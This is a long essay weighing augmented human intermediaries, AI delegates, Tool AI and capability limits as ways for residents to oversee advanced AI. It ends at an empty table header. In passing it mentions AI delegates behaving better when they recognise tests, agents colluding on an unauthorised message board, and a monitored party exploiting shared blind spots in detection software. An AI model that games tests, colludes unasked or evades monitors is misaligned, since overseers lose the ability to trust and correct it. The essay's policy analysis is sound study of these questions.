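Ana might also come to represent the city without a vote. She might begin by asking the AI about her own street's water, explain its answers well, and find a year later that the council relies on her. In *The Representative Claim*, Michael Saward argues that political theorists should take unelected representatives seriously. In his account, representation begins when someone claims to speak for others and continues only if people accept the claim.

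A claim to speak for people also describes them. Suppose the company that made Ana's implant presents her as the voice of practical households who just want reliable water. That description leaves out the river families, who care more about their old water rights. In *What's going on in representation?*, Saward gives the example of the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice and had not asked him to. "It's cheeky but I hope they're glad I do," he added. Saward thinks such claims can draw attention to neglected people and silence them at the same time.

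*Fragments of equality in representative politics* (Saward, 2016) argues that a claim to speak for others has democratic legitimacy to the extent that the people concerned go on accepting it, openly and without coercion. It offers no independent test of a good representative. Legitimacy also depends on whether other people can make rival claims and whether anyone can dispute a claim, so high approval is weaker evidence of legitimacy where people have little chance to object.

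By this measure, Ana could be much loved and still have weak legitimacy. The residents know about the talks mainly from her, and some may be afraid to criticise the person who can follow the rota for their water supply. Critics of accounts like Saward's call them a "normative dead end", because if representatives shape what people want, responding to those wants proves little. Lisa Disch, who defends this approach, replies that citizens should examine how their preferences came about, including who had the resources to make claims and who had a chance to answer. A city with one augmented interpreter would do badly on both counts. Where people cannot yet choose freely, Saward suggests favouring claimants who are working to make free choice possible. If nobody had appointed Ana, she could improve her standing by publishing her notes, helping to train a competitor and asking the council to hold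 an election.

Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative just by treating her as one, even if she doesn't know or doesn't want it. If Ana remarks that night-time cuts sound reasonable and the AI records this as the city's agreement, she has accidentally represented a million people. Under Salkin's test, an audience should first establish that the person knows enough to speak for the group, is willing to do so, and has or would have the group's authorisation. It should also check whether anything counts against treating her as the group's representative. The AI's operators could build in a similar check, much as a bank asks for a power of attorney before it lets one person withdraw money from another's account.

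### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato wanted rule by experts devoted to the common good, whom he called guardians. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) takes this idea seriously as the main rival to democracy. His imagined guardians accept that everyone's interests count equally, claim only to know better than most people how to serve those interests, and ask for exclusive authority to do so. They point out that people already trust doctors with their lives and pilots with their safety. In an essay from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl lists what such rulers would need: moral knowledge of what is good for the public, practical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the ability and will to pursue it.

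Dahl's first objection is that relying on an expert is different from letting the expert make the final decision. A good doctor knows more than her patient about the disease and its treatment, but the patient decides whether to have it. Dahl quotes the saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Unlike a doctor, a government also enforces its decisions on people who disagree, if necessary by imprisoning them.

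Dahl then argues that governing requires more than scientific knowledge. Nearly every policy balances one good against another, such as help for the old against burdens on the young, and expertise can't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Even people who agree on the goal often have good reason to disagree about the means. Knowledge also doesn't make anyone incorruptible. He expects even guardians who start out wise and worthy to abuse their power within a few years or generations. Somebody would also have to choose the first guardians, replace them and remove the bad ones. If guardians chose their own successors, he thinks selection could easily come to depend on birth instead of talent.

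Dahl concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than the rest that they should have complete and final authority over a state. The best reply is that augmentation might make this false. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and competencies that some people inevitably have more of than others, and questions universal suffrage on that basis. Among ordinary people these differences are modest and hard to measure, but an implant would be meant to widen them, and the city might have records of the results. If Ana had predicted the last ten shortages to within a day and the council had missed all ten, the council could hardly claim to manage water as well as she does.

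Having experts advise rather than decide works if the people in charge understand roughly what they are accepting or refusing. A patient who refuses an operation knows that she may die without it. If the residents cannot understand even that much about the AI's offer, their final say is a formality, and Ana might reasonably ask why the city should risk its water supply to preserve it.

This weakens Dahl's claim about knowledge of means, but his other arguments hold up fairly well. Ana can't learn from her ten correct predictions how much a gardener's income is worth compared with a clean shower, and greater ability would make any corruption on her part harder to detect. Choosing her successors would also be harder than in Plato's city, because a successor would need surgery and funding, and the existing intermediaries might control both.

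Dahl gives the residents good reason to refuse Ana complete and final authority, even if she is far more capable than they are, but much less reason to refuse an interpreter or negotiator whom they can overrule. He admits that reconciling democracy with reliance on experts is a serious problem but says he will have to ignore it in that book, so the intermediary's supporters still have most of their case to make.

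### Supporting a decision or making it

Dahl makes an exception for adults who cannot look after themselves, provided that a court or another independent process has established this. In many countries a court can then appoint a guardian, who may decide where the person lives, how to spend her money and what medical treatment she has. Compared with Ana and the AI, the residents might all seem to need a guardian, and Wikler's argument about paternalism shows how a well-meaning augmented person could reach that conclusion.

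The disability-rights movement has opposed this kind of reasoning for decades. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as requiring states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. Instead of a guardian deciding for the person, a supporter helps her decide for herself, for example by explaining a tenancy in plain language, visiting the flat with her, or telling the landlord what she has decided.

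Some governments do not accept the committee's reading. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. Somebody has to decide for a man in a coma, because support such as plain-language explanations cannot help him choose. The committee says that when real efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own idea of the person's best interests. Critics doubt that this differs much from guardianship in the hardest cases, though it does at least direct attention to what the man used to say about hospitals.

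Courts have often declared people incapable who only needed more time or a clearer explanation. Ana should remember this if she starts to think the residents can't understand the reservoir. In the vote over summer water pressure, she could act as a supporter by asking the gardeners how a dry September would affect them before she settled on a recommendation. She would then work out several plans, including some she disliked, and describe how each would affect daily life, including which streets would have to queue for water and for how many weeks. She would also say how sure she was. Before the vote, she could ask a few dozen residents to explain the plans back to her, and rewrite the parts they misunderstood. She could give her own opinion, clearly marked as hers. If the residents still chose full pressure, she would take that decision to the AI and try to get the best plan for carrying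 it out.

Article 12 of the convention also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and says that measures affecting a person's legal capacity should last for the shortest time possible and be reviewed regularly and independently. Undue influence is the greatest danger with Ana, because a supporter who chooses which plans people see, and in what order, can often get the result she wants without overruling anyone.

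The comparison has limits, because a disabled woman choosing a flat decides mainly for herself, while the residents decide for one another. Ana would have to support a million partly conflicting wills, so she needs a vote or some other procedure to settle whose wishes prevail. If substations start failing at three in the morning, she can't ask anybody. The nearest thing to support would be an advance instruction, like the ones some people write before an operation. The residents might decide beforehand that hospitals get priority for power, and that Ana may halt the system but not sign anything.

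### When a bribe pays

An economist would ask what makes it worth Ana's while to follow these rules. Suppose somebody offers her a bribe worth $b$ to her for slipping a bad clause into the agreement. The residents detect the betrayal with probability $p$, and if they do, she loses $L$, which includes her salary, her reputation and perhaps her freedom. If she cares only about her own gain, she stays faithful when

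$$b < pL.$$

If the bribe is 10 and the loss from being caught is 40, the check deters the intermediary only when $10 < 40p$, so the probability of detection, $p$, must exceed 0.25. If the residents follow so little of the talks that they would detect a betrayal only one time in ten, her expected loss is 4, so she takes the bribe and the check fails.

The council could appoint five rival intermediaries to go through her work. Suppose each would detect the betrayal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

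$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

which raises Ana's expected loss to about 16, and she refuses the bribe. Even three rivals would be just enough, at 0.27.

Independence does nearly all the work here. Suppose all five rivals use software from the same supplier, and it hides 80 per cent of possible betrayals from every one of them. Each independently detects half of those that remain, so each still has a detection rate of 0.1. Together, though, they detect only

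$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.5^5) \approx 0.19,$$

and Ana takes the bribe. If the software hides 90 per cent and every rival detects all the rest, five of them do no better than one. These figures also assume that Ana picks her betrayal at random. If she uses the same software and knows what it misses, she can pick something it will never show to anybody, and $p$ falls to zero.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent. Suppose each of the five independent rivals has a 5 per cent chance of accusing Ana when she has done nothing wrong, perhaps in the hope of getting her job. The chance that at least one accuses an honest Ana is about 23 per cent. If the council punishes her after any accusation, an honest Ana loses about 9 on average and a disloyal one about 16. Betrayal adds only about 7 to her expected loss, less than the bribe, so a calculating Ana accepts it even though her rivals are independent.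 The council has to investigate accusations before acting on them, or the rivals may do more harm than good.

The bribe could also be larger than 10. Someone who stood to gain control of a city's water might offer 50, and then no level of detection would deter Ana, because she would lose only 40 even if she were certain to be caught ($p = 1$). The loss of 40 deters her only if the council would impose it. If nobody else can follow the AI, the council may catch Ana and keep her on anyway. Rivals help with this even if they are bad at catching her, because one of them could replace her.

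Mansbridge objects to relying on punishment in this way. She recommends putting effort into choosing a representative who already wants what her constituents want, instead of watching her closely. In the model, this adds a term $m$ for how much betrayal would trouble Ana's conscience, and she stays faithful when $b < pL + m$. At the residents' own detection rate of 0.1, she would refuse a bribe of 10 if $m$ were greater than 6. Mansbridge would still keep some sanctions in the background, and she would expect the representative to explain her reasons and answer questions so that both sides could find out whether they still wanted the same things.

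This is attractive for a city that can't monitor much, but the council chooses Ana before her operation and depends on her conscience afterwards. The council can't measure $m$ directly, so it might not notice if an upgrade lowers it. Regular questioning might reveal the change, unless she becomes much better at sounding sincere.

### Making betrayal harder

Narrow mandates are probably the easiest protection to adopt, and they limit what a bribe can buy. If Ana can agree a water rota for six months but can't transfer control of the pumps, nobody has reason to offer her a bribe as large as the pumps are worth. The council could also make every agreement expire unless it votes to renew it, and have the AI's operators stop accepting Ana's instructions as soon as it withdraws her mandate. A narrow mandate suits a negotiator better than an overseer, who may need to respond overnight to something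 no one foresaw. And if the council has to renew forty small agreements every month, it may soon renew them all without reading them.

Dismissal should end Ana's authority but leave her implant in place and working. Removing it might require surgery, and by then she may depend on it to remember her own appointments. A council that could threaten to switch it off would have a very large $L$ to hold over her, but so would anyone who gained influence over the clinic, and they could use it to make her betray the city.

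Rival intermediaries are worth paying for if they differ from one another. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list mutual evaluation among seven ways to hold international bodies to account when nobody can vote them out, along with control of budgets, courts, and damage to reputation. The city should buy the rivals' implants from different companies and have different offices employ them. They would still share some blind spots because they all have implants. For example, none has much reason to question the exemption that keeps implants running during power cuts. An engineer with a spreadsheet and no implant might detect only one betrayal in twenty, but if she notices things that augmented people overlook, adding her could improve detection more than adding a sixth augmented rival.

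The residents could elect Ana, which would give her clear authority and let them judge her character. But elections favor persuasive candidates, and an augmented incumbent might be extremely persuasive. She could also control much of what voters know about her record. The residents could instead choose someone by lottery, which would make it difficult to buy influence over the winner in advance, because nobody would know who it would be. But a lottery can't select for honesty or skill, and because a fair one has to let people refuse brain surgery, the winner would come from an unusual group of volunteers.

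A lottery may be a better way to choose the people who question Ana. British Columbia once asked a citizens' assembly of unelected non-professionals to assess and redesign its electoral system. A similar panel of unaugmented residents could spend several weeks on one proposed agreement, call Ana and her rivals as witnesses, and report to the council. The members could not check every clause, but they could notice when two augmented witnesses contradicted each other or when Ana could not give a clear answer to a simple question.

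Public ownership of the devices would prevent a company from using them to push its own products or changing the software for commercial reasons. But the government would gain a similar power, and might be tempted to adjust the implant of an intermediary who kept embarrassing it. The city could own the device and still require several independent parties, including Ana's doctor, to approve each update.

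Logs of what the AI contributed to Ana's decisions would also help. If her assistant's expectations turned another refusal into an acceptance, an inspector could see how it happened from a log of the signal's strength, those expectations, the software version and the final message. Without that log, even Ana might not be able to tell what had happened.

Suppose Ana's device sends 1,000 decisions a year, a supplier has tampered with 20, and inspectors read the logs of 50 chosen at random. If they recognise tampering whenever they see it, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If the supplier tampered with only one decision, their chance falls to 5 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting repeated tampering than a single, well-chosen corrupt decision, so inspectors should examine every important decision and sample the rest.

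### Inspecting a device inside someone's head

Inspecting Ana's implant, unlike inspecting a water company's pump, could invade her privacy. The implant may hold recordings made while she was grieving, doubting the mayor or thinking about leaving her husband. The more thoroughly the city checks that her words followed her intentions, the more it may learn about her other thoughts.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO describes as the first global standard in the field. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, the drafting group drew on more than 8,000 contributions, and its chairs were the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and Nita Farahany, who has co-written a proposal that AI in implants should owe its users fiduciary duties. The Recommendation is non-binding guidance. According to UN News' *Mind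 over machine* (2025), its aims include freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control of their own minds and bodies, and accountability for developers, researchers and users.

In Ana's case, those two aims conflict. *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law-firm summary in Inside Privacy, lists strict safeguards against misuse of neural data and a right to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. It also says that governments should make sure nobody uses the technology for surveillance. But the UNESCO Recommendation it summarizes also calls for transparency from everyone involved in a device's life cycle. A council could cite that principle to demand Ana's recordings, and she could cite nearly all the other provisions to refuse. Her right to stop at any time would also let her switch the implant off halfway through the talks, so the city needs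 a replacement ready to protect her freedom as well as its own safety.

Some of the provisions raise doubts about whether her job should exist. Governments are supposed to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, as well as enhancements that undermine equal opportunity. A well-paid public office open only to people with implants looks like indirect pressure, and it excludes everyone else. A defender could answer that nobody has to apply, and that cities also employ divers without pressing anyone to dive. That answer is reasonable while there are five such jobs, but much less so if most good jobs come to require an implant, as some advocates of merging predict.

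National and state laws on neural data go further than guidance, but they mostly address a different problem. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer-privacy laws. The two state laws are mainly for businesses and their customers, so they offer little help to a city that wants to inspect its own negotiator's implant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that privacy laws tend to control who sees data and may do little to stop a device from nudging its user.

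The best compromise may be to record the machine in detail and the brain as little as possible. For each binding decision, the log could hold the assistant's suggestions, the software version, the message sent, and a single number for how strongly the brain signal favoured that message. The raw brain recordings could stay encrypted on the device for a fixed period. If someone disputed a decision, a judge could order an independent examiner to check the relevant few seconds and report only whether the message matched the signal. Aviation has a roughly similar arrangement, in which crash investigators may listen to cockpit recordings that airlines can use only for limited purposes.

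It would not protect Ana's privacy completely. If her assistant suggests three ways of apologising to her husband just before a vote, its half of the conversation reveals much of hers. She could keep a separate assistant for private matters, or mark periods as off duty, but she might also use those periods to take a bribe. The council has to accept that it will miss some betrayals in order to leave her some privacy. It should ask for her consent to the log before the operation, while she can still turn down the job without losing part of her memory.

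### Who gets the first implants

All of these arrangements depend on who can become augmented. If enhancement grows out of today's medical trials, some of the first augmented people may be disabled adults, a group that courts have sometimes placed under guardians. They would know better than most what it is like to have someone else speak for them. But patients have to live within reach of a hospital that does the operation and have help at home, and some medical conditions may rule them out.

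Healthy users would probably come later, and if the price stayed near Core Memory's estimate for gene therapy, most would need someone else to pay. UNESCO's Recommendation promotes broad access and asks that neurotechnology not create new inequalities. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that governments are to ensure fair access to therapeutic technologies. That would help a paralysed man, but it gives a healthy woman from a poor district no clear claim to an enhancement, even though her district may need someone to represent it in the talks.

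Unequal access to implants would make intermediaries unrepresentative even if they were chosen by a fair lottery. Suppose half of a city's residents live in the hill districts but hold only 10 per cent of the implants. If the city draws five intermediaries at random from everyone who has an implant, the chance that none comes from the hills is about $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. If it draws them from the whole population, the chance is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent.

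Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861, when British workers could not vote, whether any member of Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a workingman". Mill was not accusing the members of deliberately sacrificing the workers. Similarly, five honest intermediaries from the river districts might never think about what low water pressure does to a fourth-floor tap on a hill.

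The city could avoid this by choosing its intermediaries first and paying for their implants afterwards. It would have to fund their medical care for life, or they would depend on whoever offered to pay next. Some of those chosen would refuse the operation, as UNESCO's rule against pressure entitles them to do. If the refusals came mostly from one district, perhaps for religious reasons, that district would still need a seat at the talks. The city would then have to slow the talks enough for an unaugmented person to take part.

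## Other ways for people to deal with advanced AI

The sixth premise is that no other arrangement does better than an augmented intermediary. But if the city can slow the talks enough for one unaugmented person to take part, it might slow them for everyone and manage without Ana. It could also send AI delegates, give its ordinary officials better tools, limit how capable the AI may become, or offer every resident an implant.

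### AI delegates

Each resident could have her own AI delegate. It would learn what she wants by talking with her, negotiate the water rota with her neighbours' delegates and bring her the result to approve. To do this well, it would have to know what she wants, stay loyal to her and understand the city's AI.

The evidence on whether an AI system can learn what someone wants is mixed. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the models matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers, her model would get about 68 per cent right.

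Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues found a weaker match in 2025, when they ran 19 studies on a representative American panel and on AI "digital twins" of its members. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were models given only a person's demographic details. A twin can score well by giving the most common answer, even if it captures little about the individual. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the twins captured the differences between people exactly and 0 means they missed them. The twins also did worse on political questions, and better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Residents who already struggle to be heard might therefore get the least accurate delegates.

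Newer models may do better, and a real delegate could ask its owner when it was unsure. But even high accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair result for the city. Suppose 60 per cent of residents want equal shares of water and 40 per cent want rationing by price. If the delegates misreport a quarter of each group, the share who appear to want equal shares is

$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55,$$

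and equal shares still win. Now suppose the delegates misreport 30 per cent of the people who want equal shares and nobody else, perhaps because the supplier trained them on text that favours markets. Only 42 per cent now appear to want equal shares, so price rationing wins, although the delegates are right about 82 per cent of residents instead of 75.

Dean, who wants AI systems to represent people, describes a further difficulty. People react differently to the same choice when the wording changes, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A resident might accept a rota that keeps her water on two nights in three and reject one that cuts it off every third night, though the two are identical. Whoever words the question may therefore determine her answer. Dean hopes personal AI systems will coach people out of such habits, but until they do, a delegate has to decide which answer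 to report.

A delegate is still much easier to test than Ana. The city could put it through a thousand invented negotiations before appointing it, changing one fact at a time to see the effect. If an update went wrong, the city could restore an earlier version in an afternoon. Ana would need years to complete that many trials and would remember the earlier ones, and the city could not restore her to an earlier state. The tests would be less informative if the delegate recognised them as tests and behaved better than it would in real talks.

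AI delegates are also easy to copy, whereas a second Ana needs surgery and training. But copies share their faults, so a million delegates from one supplier could all overlook the same clause. They might also cooperate in ways nobody asked for, as the agents in METR's report did on their unauthorised message board.

A delegate simple enough for residents to understand may miss the cracked pipes, and one capable enough to notice them is itself an advanced AI that the residents can't check. This is the hardest problem, and it is what led the city to consider Ana. Armstrong's chain of AI systems is meant to get from the simple delegate to the capable one in small steps, but each step has to work. Ana would also be hard to check, though the residents at least know roughly what motivates a person.

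### Keeping AI a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that nobody build the kind of system Ana would have to face. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent at one task, and a chatbot that waits for questions is general without being very autonomous. People have all three, and Aguirre thinks an AI that matched top human ability in each could replace them entirely. He wants governments to prevent that combination and developers to make "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as people can control it.

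In the city, an engineer would then run the water supply herself. If she considered lowering the pressure at night, one program could simulate the flow and another could search old repair records. She could ask a third what might go wrong, and it might list dirty groundwater and cracked pipes. She could question each program separately, and none would pursue a plan of its own.

Aguirre would rely mainly on controlling computation for enforcement. Companies would have to report how much they used to train and run their models, and governments would set hard caps on both. Capping training limits how powerful a system becomes, and capping operation also limits how fast it runs. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so manufacturers could build in security features that help enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability,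 so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Safe harbours would protect developers of more limited systems, and the most dangerous systems would need safety guarantees before anyone trained them.

A fixed cap on training computation becomes looser as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after five years the cap would allow a model that would have needed 32 times as much computation at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to such gains in efficiency. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had built their products around the old one.

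Autonomy may be even harder to restrict. A developer can turn a capable tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and letting it act on its answers. Aguirre himself describes strong incentives to do this. Companies hope to capture a large part of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output by automating labour, and governments fear that rivals will do so first. He thinks political will is what is missing.

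Good tools also don't guarantee good decisions. In the British experiment on medical advice, a language model that did very well alone gave its users no advantage. The city's engineers would need training and time to question the tools' output. This would be expensive, but easier to arrange than brain surgery and easier to abandon if it failed.

Dean thinks restraining AI is itself dangerous. He compares "shackled" AI systems to stockpiled nuclear weapons, which someone could steal or set off, and expects that other AI systems could help unlock the shackled ones. This is a good objection to building a very dangerous system and relying on restraints to keep it safe. It has less force against Aguirre, who wants to leave such systems unbuilt, at least until people know how to make them safe and have decided together to build them.

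Aguirre's plan would remove most of the reason to appoint Ana, and he might be reluctant to augment her anyway. He lists the bioengineering of humans among the technologies on which societies have already set limits. But if a neighbouring country builds an autonomous superhuman AI and the city has to deal with it, officials with tools may not be able to keep up.

### Limits that depend on human ability

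OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, would let AI surpass people but limit by how much. Its first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods increases and as human capabilities grow. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

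Altman and Brockman reason that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The intermediary proposal addresses the same worry by trying to raise a few people's understanding, whereas Altman and Brockman would hold the AI back. They want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing. According to Business Today, Brockman expects that reading models' written reasoning, one current monitoring method, will become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down.

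As a measure of AI ability, they favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of this score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later OpenAI models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

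OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for the measure eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that today's varied AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. He proposed that developers stay below a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also acknowledged several weaknesses, which are listed in Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it may bring large gains in intelligence.

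Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful but incomplete. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A limit set at GPT-4's score would hardly have held back GPT-5.2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes, still considers perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit.

Perplexity is especially ill-suited to a limit set "relative to people". People can also try to guess the next token, but Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models do it better. By this measure, machines passed humans long before anyone would have trusted them with a city's water. The limit would need a different test of how far an AI is ahead of people at the things the residents care about.

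Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post on X that NDTV Profit reproduced, and said the details would matter a lot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares OpenAI's title, argues that the whole proposal is a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a rule that developers must prove their safeguards would stop some of them if anyone enforced it. But the proposed limit can move and has no starting point or inspector, so it doesn't yet restrict anybody.

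Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that Altman, the head of a leading AI company, should worry about the pace of AI as if he could do nothing about it. OpenAI answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious ones. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

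On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive published a more detailed plan for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his plan includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. An inspector could verify a waiting period by checking dates, which is much easier than comparing machine and human intelligence. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, replied to Amodei that the law should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

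### Whose abilities count?

OpenAI doesn't define the "human capabilities" whose growth would loosen the limits. If only a few people are augmented, the definition matters a great deal. Suppose the rule allows an AI to be twice as capable as people, in some invented unit on which every unaugmented resident scores 1. The city then augments 1,000 of its million residents, and each of them scores 10. The average rises to

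$$\frac{999{,}000 \times 1 + 1{,}000 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1.009,$$

so the AI may score about 2.02. If the rule uses the median resident, the limit stays at 2. But if it uses the most capable person, the limit jumps to 20, and the 999,000 residents whose abilities haven't changed face an AI twenty times as capable as they are. They would need Ana far more than before, because her implant had raised the limit.

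Basing the limit on the most capable person would also give AI developers a reason to pay for implants. OpenAI, which has invested in Merge Labs, could help loosen the limit on its own models. Nothing in the essay suggests that Altman and Brockman intend this, and they may have been thinking of education or better software. In another statement, OpenAI describes increasing people's capabilities as part of AI's purpose. But if work done with AI assistance counts as human ability, the limit meant to restrain AI would rise with each better assistant, which would justify a more capable AI.

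The median is safer, though it can also fail to reflect some people's abilities. If 60 per cent of residents had implants, the median resident would be augmented, and the limit could rise sharply even for the 40 per cent without them. A rule meant to keep everyone in control should probably measure what unaugmented people can understand, as long as a substantial number of them remain. In an earlier statement that The Decoder covered, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits of advanced AI systems. The residents would have good reason to insist on voting on the definition, since it would determine whether Ana's abilities could raise the limit for everyone.

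### An implant for everyone

If every resident had an implant as good as Ana's, people could question the AI themselves, and most of the worry about her loyalty would disappear. The implant would have to work in healthy people, cost little and be safe enough to put into a million of them. It would also help only as long as augmented people could understand advanced AI.

Offering an implant to everyone also puts pressure on people who would rather not have one. Suppose two engineers compete for a job worth 10 to each of them, and the pain and risk of surgery are as bad as losing 3. If neither gets an implant, each has an even chance of the job, which is worth 5. If only one gets an implant, she is sure of the job and ends up with 7, while the other gets nothing. If both get implants, their chances are even again, but each has gone through surgery and expects only 2. Each engineer does better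 with the implant whatever the other does, so both get one and end up worse off than if neither had.

The example assumes that the implant only helps one engineer beat another. If it also gave each engineer a direct benefit worth more than 3, such as remembering everything she read, both would gain from the operation. Advocates expect such benefits to be large. But someone who would benefit little or faced unusually high risks would be under just as much pressure to have the operation, and an employer might not care.

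The city could protect people who declined implants by forbidding employers to require them, except for a few jobs, and by conducting public business in a form that anyone could follow. Like a rule that shops must accept cash after most customers have stopped using it, these obligations would become easier to resent as fewer people benefited. If 5 per cent of residents refused, 50,000 people would still need officials who worked at their speed, or someone to deal with the AI for them. Universal augmentation could therefore bring back intermediaries, who would serve a minority with less power to dismiss them.

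Augmenting everyone would also spread the risks of an implant across the whole population. A faulty update to Ana's device could ruin one negotiation, but the same update in a million devices could change the voters who were supposed to notice the fault. If everybody's values drifted together, the city would have no unaugmented group to compare them with, and the new values would look normal. Parents might also have to decide for a child too young to consent, because waiting until adulthood could leave her behind her classmates.

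### The best case for intermediaries

Ana's clear advantage over an AI delegate is that she is a legal person, who can sign an agreement, give evidence under oath and go to prison for taking a bribe. She also lives in the city and will drink the water she negotiates for. In the bribe model, punishment deters her because she has a salary and her freedom to lose. A delegate has neither, and although a court could fine its maker, a company with millions of customers might treat the fine as an ordinary cost.

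But an ordinary official with good tools is also a legal person who drinks the water. Ana is a better choice than he is only if she can follow things that he can't, even with software and more time. The proposal is therefore strongest if people have neither kept AI a tool nor agreed on limits in time, and ordinary officials have fallen too far behind to follow it. Augmenting a few volunteers would then expose far fewer people to surgery than augmenting everyone. If one operation in 1,000 caused serious harm, the city could expect about 1,000 injuries among a million residents, but probably none among five volunteers.

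Intermediaries might also be a temporary measure. The city might need Ana only until engineers learned to verify AI delegates, or until implants became safe and cheap enough for everyone who wanted one. Her term might last only as long as the cyborg period in the kinds of work she does. Residents might reasonably accept more risk from an arrangement that lasted ten years than from a permanent one, particularly if they would otherwise face the AI during those years with nobody who understood it.

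### Giving up the job

However, intermediaries may not step down when the transition ends. By stepping down, Ana would lose income and influence, and perhaps free maintenance of an implant she had come to rely on. She would also be best placed to tell the council whether the delegates were ready. She could honestly find another problem every year, because a new technology always has one. Dean makes a similar point about governments and companies. He expects their machinery to disappear only if those with an interest in keeping it come to see the advantages of a replacement.

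The city could also become more dependent on Ana without anyone intending it. Suppose it starts with 40 engineers who understand the water system well enough to manage without her. If four retire each year and the city trains no replacements because she does the work, none are left after ten years. The arrangement meant to get the city through the transition would then prolong it. Altman and Brockman, who reject a gradual handover of control to AI, warn that it could happen by accident as well as on purpose, and the same is true of a handover to Ana.

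Temporary powers sometimes end on time. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they generally gave the power back. Later Sulla held the office without a fixed limit, though he resigned, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar took it for life. When the early dictators stepped down, Rome had many other men who could command an army as well as they could, but if Ana stepped down, there might be nobody else who could do her job.

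An end date would therefore help only if the city prepared for it. The council could make Ana's office expire unless residents voted to renew it, and have unaugmented people judge whether the transition was over. It could keep training engineers and run part of the water system without her for a month each year. If those months went badly, the council would learn that it still needed her and which skills it had to rebuild. Residents would have to pay for this preparation while she was doing well, when it would seem least necessary.

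| Arrangement | 1. Can it keep up with advanced AI? | 2. Are the words and decisions people's own? | 3. Do the values stay human? | 4. Does it side with unaugmented people? | 5. Can they authorise and check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
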